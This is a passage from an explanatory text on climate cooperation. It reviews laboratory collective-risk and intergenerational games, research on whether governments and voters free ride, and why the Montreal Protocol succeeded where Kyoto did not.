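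Milinski's team ran the game at three levels of risk, with ten groups at each. Each player's fair share of the target was €20.

| Risk of losing everything if the group misses the target | Player's earnings if all give €20 | Player's average earnings if nobody gives | Groups that reached the target |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | €20 | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €20 | €36 | 0 of 10 |

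At a risk of 10%, players earn more on average by giving nothing, so those groups had little reason to try. At 90%, the players are in a coordination game. If the other five give €100 between them, the sixth is sure to keep €20 by making up the difference, but keeps only €4 on average by giving nothing. Yet half of these groups failed. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma* notes that most groups that failed missed the target by a small margin. A narrow miss is the worst way to fail, because the players have given away nearly half of their money and will probably lose the rest.

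Such failures happen partly because many people are conditional cooperators, who contribute if they expect others to. In 2001 Urs Fischbacher, Simon Gächter and Ernst Fehr asked students how much they would put into a shared fund for each average amount the others might put in. About half gave more when the others gave more, and about a third were free riders. A few people who hold back early can therefore discourage many others from contributing.

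### Do disasters along the way help?

People might cooperate more once they start to suffer damage. Milinski and Innocenti (2026), in *Climate extreme events and climate change are enforced by extortionate freeriders*, tested this with 540 students in Nottingham, in 90 groups of six. Each student had £40, the target was £120 and the risk was 90%. Thirty groups played the usual game. The other sixty faced a simulated climate disaster in rounds 2, 4, 6 and 8 unless they were on course for the target. In half of these groups, each disaster cost every player £1. In the rest, the cost rose from £1 to £4, £8 and £16.

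Avoiding the disasters cost nothing extra, because the money also counted toward the final target. Even so, only 9 of the 30 groups with small losses and 12 of the 30 with rising losses avoided every disaster. Groups that faced disasters reached the final target about as often as groups that didn't.

Milinski and Innocenti attribute this to the 190 students, about a third of the total, who gave less than £20 over the whole game. Students' first-round contributions predicted their total contributions fairly well, and the threat of losses barely changed how the low givers behaved. Other players often made up the shortfall. In one group with four low givers, one of the remaining players gave all £40 and the other £28, and the group reached its target. Groups with more low givers were more likely to fail.

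Milinski and Innocenti call the low givers extortioners, because they leave the others to choose between paying extra and losing nearly everything. The evidence doesn't fully support this label. The researchers sorted players by their totals after the game, so a student who gave £18 because she had lost hope in her group counts as an extortioner too. The students also knew every risk from the start and had nothing to learn about them from a disaster, whereas a real flood may convince people that the danger is greater than they thought.

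### Unequal players and promises

Countries come to climate talks with unequal wealth, which some of them built up by burning fossil fuels. Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues (2011), in *Inequality, communication and the avoidance of disastrous climate change*, imitated this with 240 students in 40 groups of six, who faced a 50% risk. A computer made everyone's choices in the first three rounds. In half of the groups, every player gave €2 a round and had €34 left. In the other half, three players gave €4 a round and had €28 left, while the other three gave nothing and kept €40. In half of the groups of each kind, players could also announce how much they planned to give, without being bound by it.

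| Groups that reached the target | No announcements | Announcements |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equal players | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Unequal players | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

The payoffs help explain why inequality hurt. To reach the target and leave all six players with €20, each rich player had to give another €20 and each poor player another €8. If the group gave nothing more and risked the loss, a poor player would keep €14 on average and a rich player €20, so the rich players had nothing to gain on average from a fair split. Tavoni and colleagues found that in successful groups the rich players signalled early that they were willing to give more, and the inequality tended to disappear by the end.

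Announcements can reassure players who are willing to contribute, but they do less to change free riders. In a similar game, *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* found that communication did not change how genuine free riders behaved, but kept cooperative players contributing when their group had fallen behind.

Other experiments suggest that richer players often don't volunteer. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* reports a version in which players started with between €20 and €60 and shared the effort unfairly. Wealthy people may also be able to pay for their own protection, as rich countries do when they build sea walls. Corvinus University describes a study in 34 countries in which wealthy players tended to protect themselves and leave poorer ones exposed. It recommends matching schemes,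 in which one contribution triggers another, to encourage people to join early.

### Known and unknown thresholds in the laboratory

In 2012 Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested the prediction that countries will cooperate to avoid a catastrophe only if they know roughly where the danger begins. They put players in groups of ten. In one version, a group had to contribute 150 chips to avoid a heavy loss for everyone. In another, the required number could be anywhere between 100 and 200, and the players learned it only after contributing.

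When players knew the threshold, they could usually coordinate to stay on the safe side of it, even when they were unsure how large the loss would be. When they didn't know the threshold, cooperation collapsed and catastrophe was almost certain. A 2025 paper, *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, reports that later experiments have found the same pattern, and that groups still contribute more when they face an uncertain threshold than when they face none. Warnings about "dangerous" climate change may therefore have led governments to do more than warnings about gradual warming would have, though not necessarily enough.

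The theory predicts that cooperation will succeed if uncertainty about a tipping point is below a certain level and fail if it is above that level. Barrett and Dannenberg, in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, varied the uncertainty and found that behaviour changed sharply around that level. If real uncertainty about ice sheets is far above it, slightly better forecasts would do little for climate talks, even if they were useful for other purposes.

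### When the reward goes to later people

Players in all of these games protect their own money. In *Intra- and intergenerational discounting in the climate game*, Jacquet, Hagel and colleagues (2013) kept the basic rules of the collective-risk game but delayed the reward. Each player could contribute up to €40, and another €45 per player depended on the group contributing a total of €120. If the group fell short, it had a 90% chance of losing this reward. Some groups would receive the €45 per player the next day, and others seven weeks later. For a third set of groups, the researchers would spend the money on planting oak trees, which would benefit the climate for decades but bring the players nothing.

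When players were paid the next day, 70% of groups reached the target, but none did when the payment was replaced with oak trees. Delaying payment by seven weeks lowered the success rate much less than replacing it with trees. UBC Science's *Delayed gratification hurts climate change cooperation* reports that many players in the tree groups still gave money at first.

A selfish player would have behaved differently in the two cases. With payment the next day, a player would end up with €65 if everyone in her group gave their fair share, and about €44 on average if nobody gave anything. With trees, she would end up with €20 if everyone gave their fair share and €40 if nobody gave. But the tree groups differed from the others in more than the date of the benefit. Their reward also went to strangers and came as trees instead of cash, so someone who cared about later generations but doubted that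 a few oaks would help them might also have kept her money.

In an earlier experiment, the psychologist Kimberly Wade-Benzoni tested the effects of delay and social distance separately. She gave university staff $7 each and told them that whatever they left for another participant would grow by half. They left less if that person would take part six months later instead of the same day, and less if the person was a student at another university instead of a colleague.

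### Appeals to legacy

In *Activating the legacy motive mitigates intergenerational discounting in the climate game* (2020), Hurlstone, Price and colleagues repeated the comparison in Australia with 180 people in 30 groups. They then tried to undo the effect by appealing to people's wish to be remembered well. Before rounds 1, 4 and 7, some groups read short passages about the certainty of death, the helplessness of future generations and the sacrifices of soldiers in the Second World War.

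| Reward for reaching $120 | Groups that reached it | Average total given |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $45 for each player the next day | 9 of 10 | $116.80 |
| 72 trees | 2 of 10 | $77.20 |
| 72 trees, with the three passages | 7 of 10 | $105.20 |

This is a large effect, but there were only ten groups of each kind. Hurlstone and colleagues also had no groups that read passages on another theme, so they can't tell whether the appeal to legacy mattered or whether any earnest message about the climate would have worked. One passage told players that disregarding future generations is unethical, shortly before they had to choose, which may have shown them what the researchers hoped to see. And players had only four rounds left when they read the last passage, whereas a government would have to sustain the effect for decades.

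### Why binding votes worked

In *Cooperating with the future* (2014), Hauser, Rand and colleagues describe an online game in which players decide directly how much to leave for later groups. Five people share a pool of 100 units, and each can take up to 20. If they take 50 or less in total, the pool refills for the next five people. If they take more, every later group gets nothing. There is an 80% chance that another group will follow. Players gain nothing by holding back, so a selfish player takes 20. (The French experiment described earlier used similar rules.)

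Hauser and colleagues started 20 pools in which players chose individually. Most players (68%) cooperated, taking 10 units or less. But only 4 of the 18 pools that went on to a second group were still full. Two were full for the third group and none for the fourth. In most groups, a minority had emptied the pool.

The researchers then started 20 more pools in which the five players voted on how much each should take. Everyone received the median amount, the third-highest of the five votes. All 20 pools lasted until the game ended.

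Voting let a majority restrain a selfish minority, since three votes for 10 units outweigh two votes for 20. It also reassured conditional cooperators, who no longer had to fear that others would take more than they did or make their restraint pointless. With voting, the share of cooperators rose from 68% to 88%.

To see how much each effect could contribute, suppose that cooperators always choose 10 units, other players always choose 20, and there is always a next group.

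| Rule | Share of cooperators | Chance that one group saves the pool | Chance that the pool survives 15 groups |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each player decides alone | 68% | 15% | Almost 0% |
| Binding vote | 68% | 81% | 4% |
| Binding vote | 88% | 99% | 81% |
| Vote that binds only three of the five | 88% | 74% | 1% |

When players decide alone, all five have to cooperate to save the pool. With a vote, three are enough, which raises one group's chance of saving it from 15% to 81%. That chance is still too low for the pool to last many generations, because one bad vote destroys it for everyone who comes later. With more cooperators, the pool has a good chance of surviving all 15 generations.

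The last row covers another 20 pools that Hauser and colleagues ran with partly binding votes. Three players had to take the median of their own three votes, while the other two took what they liked without learning the result. If the three voters take 10 each, either outsider can still empty the pool by taking more. People who would otherwise cooperate also have reason to stop if they expect the outsiders to take too much. In simulations of long sequences based on players' actual decisions, 84% of pools survived 15 groups under full voting, compared with 1.5% under partial voting.

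Full voting remained fairly effective when the researchers lowered the amount a group could safely take. Each 10-unit reduction lowered the chance of saving the pool by about 15 percentage points. Making later groups less likely to exist had a smaller effect.

Voting protects the future only if most voters want to protect it. In an ordinary public goods game, even selfish people vote for a rule that makes everyone contribute, because they share the benefit. In this experiment only others benefit, so a selfish majority would vote to empty the pool. The experiment therefore fits the isolation paradox, though some players may only have needed assurance that others would cooperate.

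### Punishment by peers

There is no world government to impose such a vote on every country. In 2020 Johannes Lohse and Israel Waichman published a laboratory version of the game that let players punish one another instead. At two German universities, 420 students formed 35 sequences of four groups, with three people in each. Every member of the first group received €10. If they gave up at least €15 between them, the next group received money too. Otherwise the game ended and later groups got nothing. In about half of the sequences, players could then pay €1 to take €3 from someone in their own group.

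| Sequences that reached | No punishment | Punishment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Group 1 | 17 | 18 |
| Group 2 | 5 | 10 |
| Group 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Group 4 | 0 | 3 |

Without punishment, the results were very close to Hauser's. Again, 68% of players gave their fair share or more, and no sequence reached the fourth group. With punishment, 79% gave at least their fair share, although with so few players the increase could be due to chance. Punishment roughly doubled the number of sequences that reached the second group, because one more contributor can be enough to save a sequence.

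Players who punished others gained nothing by it and would never meet the later groups they were defending. More than 90% of the punishers said they did it out of fairness to those groups. But the money players lost through punishment cancelled out the gains from better cooperation, so average earnings didn't clearly improve. A threat of punishment works best when people believe it and it rarely has to be carried out, but many of these players apparently didn't expect anyone to punish them.

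### Looking back and looking ahead

People also respond to what earlier generations did for them. In *Forward-looking belief elicitation enhances intergenerational beneficence*, Bosetti, Dennig and colleagues studied this with 1,378 online workers in the United States, who each decided alone. A worker received 70 cents if the previous person had contributed and 50 cents if not, and could then contribute by giving up 10 cents to add 20 cents to the next person's payment. Of the workers whose predecessor had contributed, 68% contributed too, compared with 46% of the others, so one person's selfishness can make later people less likely to contribute.

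The researchers asked some workers to guess, before choosing, how many of the next four people would contribute. The question raised the share of contributors from 46% to 57% among those whose predecessor had given nothing, and to over 60% when the researchers offered no prize for a correct guess. It made little difference to the rest. Bosetti and colleagues think the question shifted workers' attention from the past to the future. They also think it brought reasons for contributing to mind first, because it mentioned only that option.

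The effect on a long chain of people would be smaller. If each person copied the one before as much as these workers did, about 60% would contribute in the long run. Asking everyone to guess first would raise that to about 66%.

When generations overlap, people can have a selfish reason to invest in the future, as in Rangel's pension model. Hauser (2025), in *Climate Change, Intergenerational Fairness, and the Promises and Pitfalls of Artificial Intelligence*, reviews an experiment by Freitas-Groff and colleagues that tested this. Overlap helped players cooperate, but there was limited evidence that self-interest alone kept them cooperating. Altruism and some expectation of being repaid also played a part.

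### From students to governments

The success rates in these games don't reliably predict how often governments will cooperate, because the rates depend on details such as the size of the reward. Comparisons between versions of a game are more informative, especially when different teams get the same result. Two teams on different continents found that groups rarely reach the target when the reward goes to planting trees, and several experiments found that cooperation collapses when the threshold is uncertain.

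The stakes are small in money but large as a share of what players have. The collective-risk game requires them to give up half their money, whereas limiting warming is estimated to cost a few percent of world output. Students may find it easy to be generous with €20 that a researcher gave them an hour earlier. But some may be less careful with the future in a game, where "later generations" are strangers who miss out on a small payment rather than people who lose their homes.

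Most players in these experiments are anonymous and cannot talk or retaliate. Governments know one another, negotiate for years and can threaten trade penalties, so the games may make cooperation look harder than it is for governments. The games may also make cooperation look easier than it is, because the groups are small and the goal is clear. Milinski told Inter Press Service that cooperation declines as groups get larger, and that real negotiations are much more complicated.

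The voting results apply better within countries than between them, because a government can enforce a law on people who voted against it, as the experimenters did. Hauser and colleagues compare their partly binding vote to the Kyoto Protocol. They also report that, among 128 countries, more democratic ones have more sustainable energy policies, even after allowing for differences in income, education and corruption. This is weak evidence that voting is the cause, because democracies differ from other countries in many other ways. The game also gave every player one vote and the same cost, and it left out coal mine owners, campaign donors and politicians seeking re-election.

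In a 2016 experiment by Milinski and other colleagues, eighteen people formed six "countries" of three, and each country elected a representative to play the collective-risk game for it, as in real diplomacy. Voters tended to choose selfish players, and fairer representatives then made up almost all of the shortfall. A representative who gives less saves her voters money if the others are willing to pay more.

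## Do governments and voters behave like free riders?

A weak climate policy looks the same whether a government is relying on other countries to cut emissions, protecting its coal industry or doubting the danger of climate change. Researchers have therefore looked for patterns that free riding would produce and other causes would not. They have also asked voters whether their support for climate policy depends on what other countries do.

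### Aklin and Mildenberger's test

In *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma*, Aklin and Mildenberger (2020) found little evidence that free riding governs climate policy. If it did, they argue, countries would act only when others did, stop when a major emitter left, and achieve little until an institution could punish cheats. They tested these predictions against policy data, archives and interviews with officials.

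Finland introduced a carbon tax in 1990, and Norway and Sweden followed in 1991, before there was any climate treaty. In 2001 President George W. Bush rejected the Kyoto Protocol, which limited only richer countries' emissions. Climate policies kept spreading even though the departure of the United States, then the world's largest emitter, gave every other government an excuse to stop. The EU opened its carbon market in 2005.

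People often cite the Byrd–Hagel resolution as evidence of free riding. In July 1997 the US Senate voted 95–0 against signing any climate treaty that exempted developing countries from limits or seriously harmed the American economy. The first condition looks like a refusal to let China and India free ride. Aklin and Mildenberger read the resolution as a product of domestic politics, with opponents of emissions cuts using other countries' exemption to argue against a policy they disliked anyway. The second condition fits that reading, as does the fact that Robert Byrd represented West Virginia, a coal state. But some senators who wanted strong climate policy also voted for the resolution, so the argument about other countries evidently appealed to more than the coal industry's allies.

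### Winners and losers inside each country

Aklin and Mildenberger think that conflict within countries explains climate policy at least as well as free riding between them. Suppose an emissions cut costs a country's coal companies 5 and is worth 8 in total to the rest of the country. The country gains 3 even if no other country acts, so it has no reason to free ride. But if ten million households share the 8, they face Olson's problem and few of them will campaign for the cut, while the coal companies will hire lobbyists to stop it.

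Colgan, Green and Hale developed a related account in *Asset Revaluation and the Existential Politics of Climate Change*. They describe a conflict between owners of assets that cause climate change, such as oil fields and cattle farms, and owners of assets that climate change threatens, such as coastal property and fisheries. Each group wants policies that protect its assets, which include workers' skills. Around Bełchatów in Poland, for example, a coal mine and its power plants employ 8,000 people directly, and the rest of a town of 60,000 depends on them indirectly.

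In this account, climate policy changes who has political power later. A law that makes coal mines less valuable leaves their owners with less money for lobbying, so the next law is easier to pass. If governments delay, warming makes beachfront hotels less valuable, and their owners have less money for lobbying. Colgan and colleagues expect the conflict to become fiercer as more people stand to lose their entire livelihood rather than part of their income.

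They also argue that scholars have mistaken obstruction for free riding. A free rider wants other countries to cut emissions, but Saudi Arabia worked to undermine the scientific report on limiting warming to 1.5°C because cuts by any country reduce the value of its oil. A promise that others would cut too would not persuade such a country.

The asset account is hard to test precisely, because many investors own assets of both kinds. Colgan and colleagues also need to allow for culture and institutions to explain why oil-rich Norway is relatively favourable to climate policy. Green draws on the asset account in her 2025 book *Existential Politics* to argue that carbon pricing, offsets and net-zero targets cater to the owners of fossil fuel assets. She would use international tax, finance and trade institutions to constrain those owners and to create more owners of green assets, who would defend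 climate policy.

### What free-riding models predict

Kennard and Schnakenberg (2023) objected in *Comment*, a response in the same journal, that standard models of collective action predict neither tit-for-tat nor complete inaction without a treaty. If they are right, Aklin and Mildenberger's evidence can't show whether free riding occurs.

The ten-country game illustrates the objection. Each country does better by not cutting, whatever the others do, so it has nothing to withdraw when another country leaves. Now suppose some cuts are cheap. Each country can make ten cuts, which cost 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and so on up to 9.5, and each cut is worth 1 to every country. Without a treaty, each country makes only the cheapest cut and ends up with 9.5. If every country made all ten cuts, each would get 50.

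Every country in this example has a climate policy before there is any treaty, yet free riding still deprives them of about four fifths of the benefit they could have had. If one country abandons its policy, the other nine carry on as before, because each still gains 0.5 from its own cheapest cut. If later cuts were worth less than earlier ones, the nine might even do slightly more after one country left, rather than retaliate by doing less.

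Climate policies continued to spread after 2001. This is evidence that something other than the threats studied in repeated games kept other countries acting, but it is not evidence against free riding.

| | Free riding without retaliation | Cooperation that depends on retaliation | Conflict inside countries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Policies before any treaty | Some, but weak | Some, but weak | Yes, where supporters win |
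| Response when a large emitter leaves | None, or slightly more effort | Others cut less | Little or none |
| Effect of a country's size | Larger countries do more | Depends on the agreement | None in particular |

In *The Persistent Absence of Empirical Evidence for Free-Riding in Global Climate Politics*, Aklin and Mildenberger (2023) argued that evidence for free riding was still missing. They had said in their original article that more nuanced versions of the theory predict the same policies as theories based on conflict within countries. They are right that weak policies everywhere are not evidence for free riding if another theory predicts them equally well.

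Free riding and conflict within countries may both help explain weak climate policy. A government under pressure from both coal miners and environmentalists may settle on a weaker policy than it would if its own country received the whole benefit of its emissions cuts. To find out how much free riding adds, researchers need a prediction that follows from free riding but not from conflict within countries.

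### Do larger countries do more?

The effect of size is one such prediction, because a large country keeps more of the benefit of its own cuts. Schmidt, Drupp and colleagues (2022), in *Testing the free-rider hypothesis in climate policy*, worked out how much stricter its policy should be. In their model, countries differ only in population, and each government considers only its own people. It then sets a carbon price of

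*τ* = *P* × *b*′

Here *P* is the country's population, and *b*′ is one person's benefit from one more ton of abatement anywhere in the world. Since *b*′ is the same everywhere, a country with ten times as many people should have a carbon price ten times as high, whatever the exact costs and benefits of abatement. A government that cared equally about everyone would use the world's population instead of its own, so all such governments would set the same price.

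Schmidt and colleagues illustrate the prediction with three countries that have fairly similar incomes per person. The actual prices are averages over all of each country's emissions, including emissions with no carbon price.

| | Population in 2020 | Predicted carbon price, as a multiple of Sweden's | Actual carbon price in 2020 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 331 million | 33 | $0.73 |
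| Japan | 126 million | 13 | $1.93 |
| Sweden | 10 million | 1 | $67.40 |

The actual order is the reverse of the predicted one. Across 195 countries, Schmidt and colleagues found no significant relationship between population and carbon prices. They still found none when they left out China and India, looked only at Europe, or dropped countries without a carbon price. Among countries with a price, controlling for income, quality of government, dependence on fossil fuels and expected climate damage didn't change the result. Allowing countries to form a coalition doesn't make the theory fit the data better, because in the model at most two countries join and one is always the largest, which strengthens the predicted effect of size.

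The data are precise enough to rule out a large effect. If governments were free riders and believed that a ton of emissions did $100 of damage worldwide, a country's carbon price would be $1 higher for each additional percent of the world's population living there. Schmidt and colleagues' estimate for all 195 countries was −$0.22, and the upper end of its margin of error was only about $0.40.

Sweden's carbon price is particularly hard to explain by self-interest. Even by Bilal and Känzig's very high estimate of climate damage, a ton of carbon dioxide costs an economy of Sweden's size only about $4.50. Cleaner air may justify a somewhat higher price, and the tax raises revenue that Sweden would otherwise have to collect another way. But the price is clearly well above what the climate benefit to Swedes would justify.

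Carbon prices are an imperfect measure of effort because they leave out regulations and subsidies, which the United States relies on more heavily. Population may also be the wrong measure of size. Nordhaus's version of the prediction uses a country's share of world output, which implies a much lower price for India.

Chen and Zeckhauser measured size by national income and reached the opposite conclusion. They estimated how far each country's pledge before the 2015 Paris conference would reduce emissions below the level otherwise expected. Countries with larger economies tended to promise larger cuts per dollar of income. The rank correlation was 0.34 across 106 countries, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means identical rankings. Chen and Zeckhauser call this "cheap riding" because most small countries promised something, but less than their share.

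Countries that had emitted more since 1970 also promised proportionally more, and the effects of both income and past emissions remained when Chen and Zeckhauser controlled for other differences. Countries more vulnerable to climate change did not pledge more. This is consistent with free riding, because a small island that may disappear under the sea can't save itself by cutting its own emissions.

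The two results differ partly because one concerns pledges and the other concerns policies in force. A large country may make an impressive pledge because other countries are watching, then fail to carry it out. Pledges cover all kinds of policy, but they depend on uncertain estimates of what emissions would otherwise have been. Overall, the price data are stronger evidence of what governments are willing to impose on their own voters, and they don't show the pattern that free riding predicts.

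Other evidence points to domestic obstacles. Schmidt and colleagues cite a survey of experts from the UN's climate bodies, who rated opposition from special interests as the most important obstacle to climate policy. Free riding ranked below most of the other obstacles in the number of experts who considered it very important. In a separate study of more than 200 countries and regions, good government and public belief in climate change were the best predictors of carbon pricing, and heavy use of fossil fuels was a major barrier.

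The right remedy depends on which obstacle matters most. Schmidt and colleagues suggest that trade sanctions may work best if free riding is the main problem. If governments mainly fear that their industries will lose business to foreign competitors, a border charge on carbon may be enough.

### Do countries copy one another?

Melnick (2025), in *Learning and Free-Riding in International Climate Policymaking*, used data on 199 countries and the EU from 1990 to 2024 and found that countries passed more climate laws after years in which other countries passed many. Countries also tended to tighten their policies at the same time. By contrast, free riding would give a country no reason to do more when others do more.

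In Melnick's explanation, countries learn from one another whether green policies are good for the economy. Suppose a country wants world abatement to equal the square of the return it expects from a green economy. If it expects a return of 2, it wants 4 units in total. It adds 3 units when another country abates 1, but only 2 when the other abates 2, which is free riding. But if the other country's extra effort persuades it that the return is 2.5, it wants 6.25 units in total and adds 4.25. In Melnick's model, learning outweighs free riding when a country is optimistic enough about green investment relative to the risk.

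South Korea may be an example. Its governing party campaigned in 2020 on a plan modelled on the EU's Green Deal, won by a landslide, and set up a working group with the Europeans to compare policies.

The correlations are weak evidence of learning, because cheaper solar panels or worse heatwaves could lead many governments to act at the same time without watching each other. When other countries' average strictness rose by one point, a typical country's rose by 0.84 to 1.01 points a year later, about what one would expect if all of them were following the same worldwide trend. Melnick allowed for a separate trend in each country, but he treats these results as a check on the usual assumptions and not as proof of cause and effect.

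He therefore looked at two American presidential elections that changed what other governments could expect from the United States. If countries make up for one another's inaction, they should have passed more climate laws after Donald Trump's victory in 2016 and fewer after Joe Biden's in 2020. There was no clear change after 2016, but after 2020 the chance that a country passed a climate law in a given month rose by about 7 percentage points, compared with an average of 12%.

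The 2016 result fits the simple free-riding model, in which a country's best choice doesn't depend on what other countries do. The 2020 result doesn't, but it is hard to interpret because governments were also preparing for a major climate summit and spending heavily to recover from the pandemic. Melnick found similar results after adjusting for differences between months and for trends within countries, but such adjustments can't fully separate the effect of Biden's election from the effects of other events that winter.

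Melnick also used a survey of about 900 climate negotiators and scientists. Countries whose pledges respondents rated as more ambitious had slightly stricter policies over the next three years. He takes this as evidence of learning, though it may show only that experts are good at predicting which governments will keep their pledges.

Melnick cites similar evidence from Rowan, who found in 2025 that stronger Paris targets were associated with stronger later pledges and called this conditional cooperation. Countries may also follow others because of trade pressure, such as the EU's carbon border charge, in which case they are responding to cost rather than new information.

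### Do voters want other countries to act too?

Governments might behave like free riders because their voters insist on it. In 2013 the political scientists Michael Bechtel and Kenneth Scheve found that people were more likely to support a climate agreement if more countries took part. Voters may think that joint action does more good, or that it is unfair to pay when others don't.

But wanting other countries to take part is different from refusing to act without them. Researchers have found little enthusiasm for strict reciprocity, in which a country limits its use of fossil fuels only if others do the same. More people supported imposing economic sanctions on polluters or publicly shaming them, particularly if the polluters were violating a treaty. So voters seem to prefer the kind of penalty Nordhaus proposed over the threat of emitting more.

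*Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change* (Aklin, Buntaine and Mildenberger, 2023) reports three experiments in ten major emitting countries that tested whether people supported more ambitious climate policies at home after learning about a foreign government's pledge. Only unconditional pledges increased support. Promises to cut emissions if others do had no such effect, even though they are a natural opening offer in a negotiation.

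This result is closer to conditional cooperation than to simple free riding or strict reciprocity, since an unconditional pledge is better evidence that others will contribute. Free riders would not become more willing to act because a foreign country had committed itself, and people who insisted on reciprocity should have welcomed an offer to act together. However, survey respondents give up nothing by stating an opinion, and a small change in opinion may not change policy.

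### How much would people pay?

Andre, Boneva and colleagues interviewed nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries for *Globally Representative Evidence on the Actual and Perceived Support for Climate Action*. They found that 69% said they would give 1% of their income to fight global warming, whereas a purely selfish person would give nothing. They also found that 86% thought people in their country should try to fight it, and 89% wanted political leaders to do more.

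Saying in an interview that you would give 1% of your income is easier than paying it every month. Andre and colleagues checked the answers against behaviour in a sample of 2,000 Americans, who could divide $450 between themselves and a climate charity. Those who said they would give 1% donated more. This suggests the answers reflect some real willingness to give, though giving away prize money is easier than paying a tax. In 2021 Swiss voters narrowly rejected a law that would have raised charges on fossil fuels and flights.

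Even if everyone kept their word, the contributions would be fairly small. If the 69% had average incomes, they would raise about 0.7% of all household income, which is less than the IPCC's estimate of the cost of limiting warming to 2°C.

People also underestimate how many others would contribute. *What We Think Others Think and Do About Climate Change* quotes the survey question, which asked how many of 100 other respondents in the person's country would give at least 1% of their household income every month. The average guess was 43, according to the research website Our World in Data, and people guessed too low in all 125 countries.

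Such pessimism could block a policy that most people want. Suppose voters will support a climate tax only if they think at least half of their fellow citizens are willing to pay. If 69% are willing but everyone believes the figure is 43%, the tax fails. In a review of earlier research, *What Drives Inaction on Climate Change?*, Fallucchi, Fares and Manzoni (2025) argue that accurate beliefs about what others do and expect can sustain conditional cooperation. If so, voters face an assurance problem, which better information could help to solve.

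The true gap may be smaller than 26 percentage points. People tend to exaggerate their own generosity in surveys, and if only 55% would really pay, a guess of 43% is off by just 12 points. Pessimism may also be partly an excuse, since someone who doesn't want to pay can justify it by saying that nobody else would. Telling that person the true figure would not make them much more willing to pay. The survey also asked only about people in the respondent's own country, so it can't show whether voters underestimate how much foreigners would pay.

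## Why have some environmental treaties worked and others failed?

Free riding and domestic opposition also threatened the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer. Yet countries have phased out 99.5% of the substances that deplete ozone, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that runs the treaty. The Kyoto Protocol followed ten years later and achieved much less. World carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels rose by more than half between 1990 and 2012, the year Kyoto's first limits expired.

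Several differences could explain why some environmental treaties worked and others failed: how many countries need to cooperate, whether a country gains by acting alone, whether cheap substitutes exist, whether countries outside the treaty are penalized, and whether anyone compensates those who lose from it.

### What the United States stood to gain

The ozone layer absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators, foams and spray cans, could destroy it. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, before any treaty existed. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and two years later 24 countries and the European Community agreed in Montreal to halve their use of the main CFCs by the late 1990s. They soon agreed to phase CFCs out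 completely, by 1996 in richer countries and 2010 in poorer ones.

In *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein compared American estimates for the two treaties. The Environmental Protection Agency produced the Montreal figures, and Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer produced the Kyoto ones.

| | Montreal Protocol | Kyoto Protocol |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cost to the United States | $21 billion | $325 billion |
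| Benefit to the United States if all members complied | $3,575 billion | $12 billion |
| Benefit to the United States if it acted alone | $1,373 billion | Close to zero |

On these figures, the United States was not in a prisoner's dilemma over ozone, because phasing out CFCs would have brought it benefits worth 65 times the cost even if no other country had joined it. The agency's estimate counted benefits through 2165 and placed a high value on avoiding more than five million deaths from skin cancer. But even if it overstated the benefits 50-fold, they would still have exceeded the cost. Many of the people saved were not yet born in 1987, but people alive then faced enough of the danger to have some selfish reason to act.

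Nordhaus and Boyer estimated that the Kyoto Protocol would cost the United States 27 times as much as the country would gain. They assumed far less climate damage than Bilal and Känzig do, so the treaty would look better on recent estimates. The US government did not have those estimates when it had to decide.

### Industry and substitutes

CFC producers resisted limits for years. DuPont, the largest, made about a quarter of the world's supply. It cut back its search for substitutes around 1980, when it no longer expected regulation. In 1986 the American industry's lobby group accepted international limits on the growth of CFC use, and DuPont said it could sell substitutes within about five years if regulation created a market for them. Early in 1988 DuPont still told senators that drastic cuts were unnecessary. A few weeks later a scientific panel reported ozone loss over the northern hemisphere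 too, and DuPont promised to stop making CFCs.

James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe argued in 1997 that DuPont also saw a commercial opportunity. CFCs brought in only about 2% of its revenue, and a ban would let it sell more expensive replacements. Edward Parson, in *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), stressed that most substitutes were not ready in 1987 and that companies found them much faster once the treaty set limits. The accounts are compatible. Producers could accept limits because they expected to have substitutes to sell, and the limits gave them a reason to pay for the research needed to develop them.

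An oil company in 1997 had no comparable alternative, because fossil fuels were nearly its whole business and solar power was still very expensive.

### Trade restrictions and payments

The Montreal Protocol barred members from trading CFCs with countries outside it, and later from importing products that contained them, such as refrigerators. Members also threatened to ban goods made using CFCs, but never did. According to the trade specialist Duncan Brack, South Korea had begun to expand its own CFC production but joined the protocol because it risked losing access to Western markets.

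Barrett explains that members had their own reason to carry out the threat to restrict trade. If they stopped making CFCs while outsiders continued, factories would move abroad and sell the same goods back to them. Restricting that trade protected both the ozone layer and the members' industries. He doubted that trade restrictions would work for the climate, because making almost anything emits greenhouse gases and customs officers could hardly work out the emissions behind each product. The EU now attempts to do so for a limited range of goods under its carbon border charge.

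Penalties alone would have treated poorer countries harshly. Suppose phasing out CFCs costs a poor country 5 and gains it 2. A penalty of 4 for staying outside the treaty would make it join, because it would lose 3 by joining and 4 by staying out. But it would be worse off than if nobody had proposed a treaty. If richer countries also paid it 3 to join, it would break even. Barrett argues that such payments made the threat of trade penalties fair.

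In 1990 members created the Multilateral Fund to cover poorer countries' costs. Its first three-year budget was $160 million, plus $80 million if China and India joined, which both soon did. Poorer countries also got about ten extra years to comply. Barrett points out that countries could still free ride, but the problem shifted from getting rich countries to cut their own emissions to getting them to pay for everyone else's cuts. Rich countries have kept paying, though in November 2026 members had to negotiate into the early hours to agree on $695 million for 2027–2029, including $335 million left over from earlier years.

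After Russia said in 1995 that it could not meet its deadline under the Montreal Protocol, other members threatened to restrict trade with it, though Barrett describes the threat as more implicit than explicit. Foreign donors also helped pay to close Russia's CFC factories.

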